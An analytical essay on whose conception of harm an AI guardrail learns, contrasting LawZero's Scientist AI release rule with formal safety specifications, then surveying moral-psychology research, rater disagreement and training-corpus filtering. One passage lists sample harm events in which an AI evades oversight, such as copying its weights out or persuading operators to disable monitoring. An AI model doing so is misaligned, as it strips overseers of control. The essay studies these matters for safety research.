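# Whose conception of harm a world model learns from text, and who can authorize it

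## What a safety system asks when it asks about harm

A world model is a model that assigns probabilities to states of the world and to the consequences of actions. A guardrail is a check that withholds an AI system's output, or blocks its action, when the predicted risk of harm passes a set threshold. Some AI safety researchers want to build the second out of the first: a world model forecasts what an action would bring about, and the guardrail refuses the action if harm is too likely. Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, boils the check down to one question, "is this proposed action from the AI agent likely to cause harm?", and a yes means that the system rejects the action. (Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025.)

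Simpler guardrails already filter what people see in chatbots and public services. *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, objects that these guardrails get far less scrutiny than the models themselves. Historically, they were proprietary classifiers, and users saw only unexplained refusals.

Whether a guardrail refuses depends on what counts as "harm". For example, a parent might ask a chatbot whether a smack will teach a four-year-old to stay out of the road, and how to give one. The guardrail has to judge whether the chatbot's draft reply will lead to harm. Someone who counts only injuries will expect very little harm, while someone who thinks hitting a child is itself a harm will expect it nearly every time a parent follows the advice. They may agree about all the immediate and long-term effects on the child and still give opposite answers. People and legal systems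 disagree about physical punishment, which makes it a useful example for the designs below.

### From text to a probability

LawZero's design, Scientist AI, is the more fully worked out of two relevant proposals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematics. The design's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. An ordinary language model instead computes probabilities for the next word.

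The first stage turns raw text into records. Some records are factual observations, meaning direct measurements, outputs of computations that someone has run, or proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something, where and when, without asserting that it is true. When the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the record shows only that the Society stated this in 2025. A parenting manual's claim that smacking does no harm would enter the corpus in the same way, as would a paediatrician's claim that it does, because the design treats contested moral claims as things people have said. Bengio and colleagues list what this sorting step must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm for it.

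In the second stage, the Predictor trains on the records to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The prior, P₀, is a probability distribution over possible causal models of the world that favours models with short descriptions. Conditioning P₀ on the dataset Dₙ of n records gives the posterior, Pₙ. The Predictor's answer Q(y | x) should come as close as computing power allows to Pₙ(y | x), the probability of statement y in context x. A model trained only on communication acts might learn only who tends to say what. So for every record that someone claimed x, the design requires training to include an unobserved variable, "x is true", and the Predictor must give that variable a probability too. A user can then ask a question in "factual syntax", which asks whether something is so rather than whether people say so. A helper model, the Explainer, proposes other unobserved statements that might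 account for the records, and the Predictor can average over these to improve its answer.

Nobody writes definitions for the words in those statements. The same string of words both states a claim and names the variable for whether that claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect the variable to get a stable meaning from all the evidence it helps explain, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements, and the claims of many authors in many languages. They call this an assumption and suggest ways to test it, such as checking whether answers stay the same across translations. The assumption is easy to believe for "rain", because rain gauges can measure it. Measurements can also establish how often a smack leaves a bruise, but not whether pain without a bruise is harm. For that, the Predictor has only the patterns in what people have written.

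### The release rule

The third stage determines whether the system releases an answer. Before the system releases the Predictor's answer q, the guardrail, which is the same Predictor used a second time, estimates the probability of a harmful event H if the system releases q and the probability of H if it releases nothing. The designers choose H and describe it in words. If releasing q raises the risk too much, the system returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". In LawZero's example, a user submits the statement that certain steps will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps will work, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause an event on the designers' list, so the system withholds the figure.

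The rule measures the increase in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of that. Say H has a 1% chance if the system stays silent and a 3% chance if it answers. The odds go from 1/99 to 3/97, the log-odds go from −4.60 to −3.48, and the gap is 1.12. A rise from 50% to 52% is also two percentage points, but its gap is only 0.08. Log-odds therefore react strongly when an answer multiplies a rare risk and weakly when it adds a little to a common one. Written out, the rule computes

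Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing)),

sets Δ to zero if it comes out negative, and withholds the answer when Δ is at least α, the guardrail's threshold. Here c is the context of the deployment, and "do" marks an intervention: the Predictor estimates what would follow if the system took that step. With α at 1, the rise from 1% to 3% stops the answer and the rise from 50% to 52% does not.

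The rule compares each reply with the default, silence. If a reply would make H less likely than silence would, Δ is zero and the system sends the reply. But the rule doesn't penalize silence itself, so it ignores the loss of a useful answer unless the designers have included that loss in H. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where abstaining carries its own risk need a separate analysis, and a worried parent at the end of a bad day is plausibly in such a setting.

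A threshold on single answers also leaves room for accumulation, because a thousand answers that each fall just under α could together do a good deal. The design therefore has another threshold, A_safe, which caps the increase in the log-odds of H over the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers anything. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it exceeds A_safe. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

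P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among Predictors with about the same training loss. C_bad is the factor by which training can increase that share. The paper argues that both are small because bringing about H would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, and the training process never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause in the world. The paper also says that nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice, so the bound structures an argument but does not yet give a number.

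### Who picks the event

The theorem takes the event H as given. Bengio and colleagues call choosing H "a normative decision" that humans should make. They describe whether designers have picked the right event as an important and very difficult question, and they leave it unresolved. They add that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure (a capable system searching for its loopholes) would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

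They treat A_safe as normative too, since it sets how much leftover risk is acceptable. In the theorem, lowering A_safe makes more Predictors count as dangerous, which may increase R_shell. They describe this trade-off but do not try to settle it. They present α more modestly, as a trigger set conservatively to allow for estimation error. That description seems too modest, because whoever sets α also decides how much extra risk a single answer may carry, and facts about estimation error cannot settle that alone.

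One reason the paper gives for going ahead with an imperfect H is that H affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. It plays no part in rewarding the Predictor, so training doesn't push the Predictor to exploit gaps in the definition. The paper also points out that the posterior can hold several readings of H's wording at once, so a hazardous reading with some probability pushes the system towards withholding.

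These are decent replies to the worry that a Predictor will game its own definition of harm, but they help less when the Predictor is honest and has learned a narrow definition. The formula that classifies a Predictor as dangerous uses the posterior's own probability of H. If the posterior's sense of "harm" leaves out pain without injury, a Predictor that copies the posterior perfectly can count as safe while letting through advice that many people would call harmful. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards as a separate question, outside their theorems.

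The sample events are large. In one, H is the event that the system has taken actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down, for instance by copying its weights to an outside server or persuading operators to switch off monitoring. In another, H is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond a specified level. Few people would defend either outcome, but someone still has to define "meaningfully" and set the level. Smacking a child is a much smaller matter, and people disagree about it much more. The theorem covers only harms that need many coordinated errors, so it does not apply to one bad reply to a parent about smacking.

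The release rule has no such limit, and LawZero plans to apply it widely. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's research director Iulian Serban says that Scientist AI will evaluate whether other AI systems' actions and responses may cause harm, and block those that may. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026) names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of systems Scientist AI would monitor. At that scale, the guardrail would check answers to parents' questions every day.

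LawZero describes Scientist AI as under development, and Be Giant reports that the first demonstrations should come in 2027. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, so money is not the obvious obstacle. But there is no trained Predictor yet, so nobody can examine its idea of harm, and for now the evidence about learned meanings has to come from existing language models. These are an imperfect stand-in because Bengio and colleagues do not plan to start the Predictor from one.

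### A specification written down

The other proposal starts with a written definition of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The strongest certificate is a formal proof covering all inputs. Where nobody can find a proof or formally define the behaviour at issue, the paper would accept an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm, provided that the estimate converges as computing power grows.

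The first example Dalrymple and colleagues give is the wish that an AI system never take an action that could plausibly cause a human to be harmed. Turning this wish into a specification requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither is easy to obtain in general, but they point to theoretical proposals for both and note that engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting. The certificate does not cover any harm the definition leaves out. If the specification for a parenting chatbot mentions only injuries, even a flawless proof guarantees only that injuries stay rare.

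Bengio is an author of both papers, but they differ on who should decide. The 2024 definition requires the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, "which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". In the 2026 paper, the designers specify H. Neither paper describes a procedure for a group to follow, at least where it defines these terms.

### Two routes to a definition, and many conceptions

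A guardrail can get its meaning of harm in two ways. Its designers can use the word "harm", or a phrase containing it, and rely on what a model has learned from its corpus. Or they can write a formal predicate, a condition with stated terms that an event either meets or doesn't. For the parent's question, the predicate might be "tissue damage that requires medical treatment" or "any pain that an adult deliberately inflicts on a person under 18". Whoever writes the predicate has to choose between such definitions, and readers can see which one they chose.

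Real systems mix the routes. *PL-Guard* (2026) builds a guardrail on probabilistic logic, using named predicates for requests about weapons, poisons, self-harm, malware and so on, each explained by an ordinary English sentence. The most general predicate covers a request for "practical real-world help to cause harm or wrongdoing rather than benign explanation". The logic is formal and the list is open to inspection, but matching a request to that sentence already requires some idea of what harm and wrongdoing are. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a mix, since a system may use several specifications, or a probability distribution over specifications that it has learned.

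A precisely worded policy may still be impossible to enforce perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a guard run by a computer can block everything a policy forbids and nothing it allows if and only if an algorithm can decide, for any text, whether the policy forbids it. For some policies no such algorithm exists, however precisely they are worded, and a guard that blocks everything they forbid must also block infinitely many outputs they allow. The proof does not estimate how often guardrails err in practice.

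Both routes depend on a distinction, familiar from John Rawls's writing on justice, between a concept and the conceptions of it. Nearly everyone who uses the word "harm" shares the concept that harm is bad for someone and that there is a reason to avoid causing it. A conception of harm specifies what counts as harm (injury, pain, a stunted life, an insult to dignity), who can suffer it, and what to compare the sufferer's condition with. The parent who smacks and the neighbour who objects hold different conceptions, but they must share the concept to disagree about whether the smack harmed the child. LawZero's release rule compares a world with the reply to a world without it, which does not settle which conception to use. It leaves open, inside H, whether a smacked child is worse off than an unpunished child, a child sent to her room, or a child who ran into the road.

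The Predictor's definition of harm can determine whether the parent gets the reply, as some invented numbers show. Let H be "the child suffers harm" and let α be 0.5. If harm means an injury that needs treatment, suppose the reply raises the probability of H from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap in log-odds is 0.18, which is below α, so the parent gets the reply. If harm means any pain an adult deliberately inflicts, suppose the reply raises the probability from 20% to 40%. The gap is then 0.98, which is above α, so the parent gets nothing. The forecast of what the parent will do can be identical in both cases.

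When a Predictor is uncertain which meaning the designers intended, it averages over the possible meanings. With even weights on the two readings the gap is 0.81, and with only 5% on the broad reading it is still 0.67, which is enough for a refusal. In this example the averaging errs on the side of caution, as Bengio and colleagues intend. But some parents believe that not smacking a child harms the child, and on their conception of harm the reply lowers the risk and the danger lies in not replying. How much each of these readings counts depends on the weight the Predictor has learned to give it.

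## How people disagree about what counts as harm

A Predictor can learn only the readings of "harm" that people write down, and those readings differ on at least four points. People disagree about who can suffer harm. An opponent of abortion counts a death where a supporter counts none, a vegan sees billions of victims in the meat trade, and some believers hold that blasphemy wrongs a god or injures a whole community. People also disagree about whether being humiliated, being offended or becoming a worse person counts as a setback.

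People also disagree about the baseline against which to measure harm. Suppose a factory pays two dollars a day in a town with no other work. People who agree on what the workers earn can still disagree about whether the job harms them, because it is a benefit compared with unemployment and a harm compared with a fair wage. Another disagreement is about how severe an effect must be to count as harm. Two neighbours can agree that a smack hurts a child and that pain is bad for her, yet one may say that a sting that fades in a minute is too slight to call harm.

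A verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" combines all of this into one answer, so two people can give the same answer for different reasons. This makes surveys and rating studies harder to interpret than they look.

### Smacking in law and in surveys

In 1979 Sweden became the first country to forbid parents to hit their children, and more than sixty states have since followed. Scotland's ban took effect in 2020 and Wales's in 2022, but English law kept a defence of "reasonable punishment", so a smack could be lawful in Carlisle and an assault ten miles away in Gretna, Scotland.

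Approval of spanking has fallen in the United States but remains common. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether a child sometimes needs a "good, hard spanking". More than four in five respondents agreed in 1986, and about seven in ten did in the early 2010s. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in 2017 that roughly one in four caregivers worldwide thought physical punishment was necessary to raise a child properly. The share ranged from a small minority in some countries to a large majority in others.

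Both questions ask whether the punishment is necessary. A parent who thinks a smack harms a child can still answer yes if she believes a lack of discipline would harm the child more. The figures therefore measure approval, and the number of people who would call a smack harmful could be much higher than the number who answer no.

### Whether every moral objection is about harm

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how much of morality concerns harm. In the 1980s the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that people everywhere treat harm, rights and justice as moral matters and treat things like dress codes as local convention. Even young children say hitting is wrong in any country, whether or not adults there allow it, but that wearing jeans to a school with a uniform is wrong only at that school.

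The anthropologist Richard Shweder disputed this. He and two colleagues questioned Americans and both Brahmin and low-caste residents of Bhubaneswar, India, about food, clothing and sex roles as well as injury and injustice. The Indian groups treated the social practices as universal obligations, while the Americans considered some of them conventions. Shweder later described three moral codes that cultures draw on to different degrees. The ethics of autonomy covers harm, rights and justice, the ethics of community covers duty and respect, and the ethics of divinity covers purity and sanctity.

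Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Indian respondents did see harm. One of the cases was a widow who eats fish. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so the widow would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. On this account, Indians and Americans agree that hurting a spouse is wrong, but disagree about what fish does and whether the dead can be harmed.

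Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to avoid this reply by using stories that would offend people but contained no victim. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In a comparison story, a girl pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him. The researchers interviewed 360 people, half adults and half children aged 10 to 12, in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. Each city's sample had equal numbers of people of higher and lower social status. After every story, the researchers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the respondent, and whether somebody should stop or punish the actor.

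The table gives the percentage of adults in each group who wanted the actor stopped or punished. The last column averages the five offensive stories and counts only answers from people who said the act hurt nobody but would bother them.

| Adults | Pushing a child off a swing | Eating the family dog | Offensive acts the respondent called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower status | 77 | 57 | 65 |
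| Recife, higher status | 80 | 40 | 47 |
| Porto Alegre, lower status | 87 | 50 | 60 |
| Porto Alegre, higher status | 93 | 33 | 41 |
| Philadelphia, lower status | 100 | 80 | 78 |
| Philadelphia, higher status | 100 | 10 | 16 |

Unlike the students at an elite American university, most other groups were willing to punish acts that they themselves had called harmless. Haidt has since stressed that social class within each nation mattered much more than nationality. But each group had only 30 people, and the Philadelphia comparison was between White students and poorer Black residents whom the interviewers met outside a McDonald's, so it doesn't separate class from race and education.

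Some respondents found victims where the researchers had intended none. In a story about a son who breaks a promise to visit his mother's grave, 11% of adults said that someone other than the son might be harmed, mostly the mother's spirit. In another story, which involved a flag, a few said that the flag itself was harmed.

Answers like these are central to the rival account in Schein and Gray's *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018). They argue that people condemn an act to the extent that they perceive an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. In their opening example, a man "intentionally gished the little girl, who cried", and readers think he did wrong even though "gish" is not a word. The victim can be a child, an animal, a group, a future generation or the environment, and the damage can be physical, mental or spiritual. So liberals and conservatives, or Brazilians and Americans,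 may share one moral template and fill it in differently.

Schein and Gray also think that acts that seem harmful come to seem wrong, and vice versa. When John Harvey Kellogg condemned masturbation, he quoted a claim that neither plague nor war had been so disastrous to humanity, and on their view he believed it.

They complain that research on "harmless wrongs" relies on the researchers' idea of harmlessness and ignores what participants see. That is unfair to the 1993 study, which asked every participant whether anyone was hurt and then analysed the responses of those who said no. Their better argument is that people given plenty of time may reason their way to "nobody was hurt" after an intuition of harm has already shaped their judgment, and they cite experiments that found perceived harm using more intuitive measures. But this argument risks making the theory impossible for any answer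 to count against, since a respondent's own denial of harm no longer settles whether she perceived any. Critics writing for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, wondered whether a promise to reduce all of morality to harm was too good to be true. Gray has largely kept his position. According to Deseret News (2025), his 2025 book *Outraged* still puts the perception of harm at the core of all moral judgment.

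If Haidt and colleagues are right, a guardrail that checks only for harm will miss much of what many people want stopped. If Schein and Gray are right, people will describe whatever they condemn as harmful, and "harm" in their writing will come to include gay marriage, vaccines and *Harry Potter*, which are among Schein and Gray's examples of things people have condemned as harmful. The second difficulty seems more serious for a model that learns the meaning of "harm" from text, because it arises whenever people argue in terms of harm, as they plainly do, regardless of what they perceive in the first half-second.

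### Harm words that have widened

The language of harm has also changed within living memory. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts such as abuse, bullying, prejudice and trauma. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) illustrates it with bullying. In the 1970s researchers used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at somebody weaker. It then spread "horizontally" to new kinds of conduct, such as shunning, online abuse and the behaviour of adults at work, and "vertically" to milder conduct, including unintentional or one-off acts.

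Horizontal creep has fair support. Haslam and colleagues describe a search of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018. Over that period, several harm words became more frequent and some appeared in a wider range of contexts. The use of "addiction", for instance, shifted from substances towards behaviours such as gaming. *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology* (Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam, 2019), an earlier analysis, found that the use of "bullying" had spread to the workplace.

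Researchers test for vertical creep by measuring how severe a word's typical use is. They take the five words on either side of each occurrence and look up how ordinary readers have rated those words for unpleasantness and emotional intensity, each from 1 to 9. They add the two scores and average the sums for each year. The average falls if a word increasingly appears among milder words, as "trauma" did in psychology abstracts. In *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?*, Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023) expected the average to fall for both words, but it rose in psychology abstracts and in a large collection of general American text. In the abstracts, clinical words such as "symptom" had become more common around both words.

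Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, then applied the measure to the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. They found no significant change for "trauma" or "anxiety". Severity rose for "depression", but the trend was no longer significant once they controlled for how much the surrounding text was about mental health. When pooled, the names of specific disorders, such as schizophrenia, appeared among milder words over time, as vertical creep predicts, even with the same control. But of 19 names tested individually, 18 showed no trend and one became more severe. These studies therefore provide only weak evidence for vertical creep: a decline in severity for "trauma" in psychology abstracts, and a decline for disorder names in one newspaper that appears only when the names are pooled. The measure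 is also indirect, because people can apply a word to milder things while it still appears among severe words.

Haslam and colleagues report that people who define bullying broadly tend to define trauma and prejudice broadly too, and that these people are more often women, politically liberal and high in empathy. Age made no difference, contrary to the stereotype that young people are touchy. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular explanations for the growing attention to harm. People on the left more often say that societies have begun to notice suffering they used to ignore, while people on the right more often say that societies have become fragile. Counting words cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the text would look the same whether a person who now calls smacking "abuse" had noticed real harm or stretched the word's meaning.

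### What raters make of a chatbot's replies

In the studies closest to a guardrail's task, people judge what AI systems produce. Researchers usually collect three to five ratings per item and treat the majority label as the truth. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected many more to study the disagreement itself. In the conversations they used, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each of the 990 conversations in one set received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. A second set of 350 went to 123 American raters, recruited in balanced numbers across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. The researchers removed 19 careless raters, leaving 104 who had each judged all 350 conversations.

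The wording of the DICES questionnaire settled some disputes about harm in advance. Raters judged whether a conversation could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm to "individuals, groups or animals", which fixes who can be harmed and roughly how bad the harm must be. They also answered questions about unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and the promotion of brands or celebrities. A "yes" to any question made the conversation unsafe overall, so "unsafe" in DICES is much broader than "harmful". Under that rule, about 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

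The company's experts, who write the guidelines for raters, were much stricter than the crowd. They disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse was true in only 4%. A guardrail built on the experts' labels would block many replies that most of this fairly diverse group of Americans thought acceptable.

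Whether a conversation is rated unsafe can depend on who rates it. In one conversation studied by Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully said that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters.

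That single conversation doesn't support a general conclusion. Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to ratings from 252 people across both sets, accounting for differences in how strict the raters were and how bad the conversations were. Across the whole collection, neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but combinations of the two did. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either sex to call one safe. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. A safer conclusion is that a designer cannot predict who will object to what from a few broad demographic labels.

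*PluriHarms* (2026) looks beyond demographic labels. It had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts, chosen to include many that people disagree about. The raters' education and experience of toxic behaviour helped explain who disagreed with whom, and so did how these traits combined with the prompt's content.

Raters also judge harm to themselves differently from harm to others. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, 79% of raters gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, and 11% did the reverse. The majority may have been thinking of more vulnerable viewers, or they may have overestimated how fragile other people are. Either way, a guardrail trained on ratings of harm to others will refuse more than one trained on ratings of harm to the raters themselves.

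*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of AI risk across cultures, extends this kind of rating to more countries. Three bilingual people who have lived in a place judge whether each reply encourages or enables material harm, illegal acts or physical danger in that place's legal and social context. They rate its cultural appropriateness separately. Under that rule, instructions for smacking a child would probably be rated unsafe in Sweden and might well be rated safe in Texas, even if raters in both places agreed about how smacking affects a child. The rule allows for differences between countries but leaves little room for differences within a country. Three raters cannot represent the gap that Haidt and colleagues found between students and their poorer neighbours in Philadelphia.

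### Where judgments converge

People agree about many harms, even though all these studies were designed to find disagreement. Between 77% and 100% of adults in every group that Haidt and colleagues interviewed wanted somebody to stop or punish the girl who pushed a boy off a swing, while the figures for eating the dog ran from 10% to 80%. Researchers have found that people in several non-Western countries and in an Amish-Mennonite community distinguish harmful acts from breaches of convention. Schein and Gray, who disagree with Haidt on most other points, also describe intuitions about murder and abuse as relatively universal. They contrast these with prostitution, religious observance, patriotism, censorship, immigration and taxation, where the damage is indirect and people can more easily dispute that it exists.

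Ratings of AI material fit the same pattern. *PluriHarms* found that imminent risks and tangible harms made prompts seem more harmful. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) studied unusually hard cases, prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. Agreement between raters on whether a prompt was harmful or safe still reached 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters agreed most at the two ends of the rating scale, and when they differed, they usually differed by a single category.

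People agree partly because the cases are simple. The girl on the playground hurts a boy because she wants the swing, and nobody defends her. When a parent inflicts the same kind of pain on the boy to teach him about traffic, opinion is divided. Similarly, nearly everyone condemns murder, but large numbers of people defend the deaths, or alleged deaths, involved in war, execution, euthanasia and abortion. People agree about grave harms when nobody disputes the victim's moral standing or claims that the alternative was worse.

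A guardrail limited to catastrophes could mostly avoid these disagreements. Let H be an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. Everyone would count the victims as people and death as a setback, almost no choice of baseline makes the event an improvement, and it is clearly severe. Designers should get nearly the same event whether they define H themselves or leave it to a model trained on text by Swedish pediatricians and Texan preachers. This makes Bengio and colleagues' focus on very large harms easier to defend.

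Some catastrophes are less clear. Voters disagree about how much economic or political power is too much for one actor, so people would dispute whether Bengio and colleagues' sample event about concentrated resources had happened. Even people who agree that a pandemic is terrible can still disagree about the threshold α, because they may differ over how much risk to accept for useful answers in virology.

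A guardrail that blocked only catastrophic harm would also let the parent receive instructions for smacking, whichever conception of harm the Predictor had learned. LawZero wants its system to block harmful responses more generally, and such a system can't follow both the Swedish and the Texan answers.

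## Whose writing reaches the training data

The weight a trained Predictor gives the Swedish and Texan readings depends partly on which Swedes and Texans wrote the text in its corpus. A view reaches the corpus only if someone with an internet connection writes it down, a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) fetches the page, and the developer's filters keep it. Leading AI developers rarely publish what they train on, so the best figures come from public crawls and open corpora, which presumably share much of their text with the Predictor's corpus.

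### Who is online and who writes

About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and another 2 billion do not, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. It is 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside, and 79% among men and 74% among women.

Most of what people do online never becomes a public page, and those who do publish are an unrepresentative sample. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on the sources that developers value highly. A fairly small number of people write most of Wikipedia, and its editors are disproportionately men and city dwellers. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on pages whose links were popular on the forum Reddit. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users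 were male and 59% were under 30.

Some people with a direct stake in the definition of harm write nothing. A four-year-old can't publish an account of being smacked, so what a corpus contains about smacking children that young comes from parents, professionals and adults remembering their childhoods.

### What the crawler collects

Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web. In June 2026 Common Crawl collected 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains. Its crawler obeys site owners who ask crawlers to stay away and tries not to overload servers. As a result, Common Crawl warns, highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented.

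Powerful institutions dominate the raw crawl less than one might expect. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ranked domains by how well other sites link to them. The bottom 99% of domains, which included a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, held about 70% of the pages with enough text to analyse. In an open copy of GPT-2's corpus, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of domains supplied 75% of the documents, with British and American news sites at the top. The two studies rank domains differently, but the contrast suggests that much of the concentration comes from developers' selection rather than from the web itself.

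Site owners also change the mix of training data when they block crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the open corpus FineWeb for state media, a category that ranges from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to outlets whose editors answer to a government. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent jump in their share came from independent publishers blocking crawlers, while the number of government-controlled pages changed far less. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the effect on the English data as a whole is small.

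The effect can be much larger in languages with little text. State media supply 17.8% of FineWeb's Uyghur pages and 7.8% of its Belarusian ones, and in both languages more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets. If such outlets routinely describe dissent as harmful, that usage will be common in a model's Uyghur training data. *Infini-News* (2026) found that some low-resource languages had no publishers in Common Crawl's news archive in some months.

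*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of web pages in a July 2026 crawl. Another survey, which counts websites rather than pages, put English at 49.6%. Arabic had 0.65% of the crawled pages and Turkish had 1.35%, although Arabic has several times as many speakers. *ABAQUS* (2026) scores 8,168 languages on the documentation and digital resources available for them. Almost three quarters score below 10, and fewer than 1% score above 75.

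Sorting pages by language also introduces errors, especially for underrepresented languages. In an example from Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), existing software labelled an English citation of an article by a Nigerian author as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. Such errors can fill a small language's corpus with text that its speakers didn't write.

### What filters remove

Developers then discard most of what the crawler fetched. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a corpus that Google built from a single crawl in 2019. The English part of that crawl contained 1.4 trillion words and punctuation marks, and Google kept 156 billion of them, about a ninth.

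One of C4's filters deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues found that the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. It was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. Only 31% of a sample of the deleted documents fell into groups of largely sexual content, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The list included "sex", so the filter would have deleted an account of rape that used the word.

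These percentages describe varieties of English, which a statistical model inferred from wording, and not who wrote the text. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the removal rate implies that its share was only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. Most of the scarcity therefore arose before that step, unless the model failed to recognise the dialect in ordinary web pages. That is possible because its makers had trained it on tweets.

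Classifiers that judge whole messages have not solved the problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on harmful messages and harmless look-alikes. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. These systems moderate messages rather than clean corpora, but a developer who used one to remove toxic text from a corpus would carry over its mistakes.

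Quality filters can remove even text that nobody finds offensive. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. It gives each document a probability of being "high quality". They ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and the use of "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. If the same holds elsewhere, a column about corporal punishment is more likely to pass the filter than a person's account of being hit.

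The filter also gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban places. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a one-point rise in a school's average score, and all the measured characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so a high score did not indicate accuracy.

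Many developers have since switched to classifiers that score how educational a page is. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewording a text in the style of Wikipedia raises its score, so the old preference partly remains. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the last phases of one model's training kept only the top 50%, and then the top 35%, of documents ranked by their suitability for school teaching. A thread in which parents argue about smacking would probably score low, though it may be better evidence of how people use the word "harm" than an encyclopedia article.

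### Copies, weights and machine-written text

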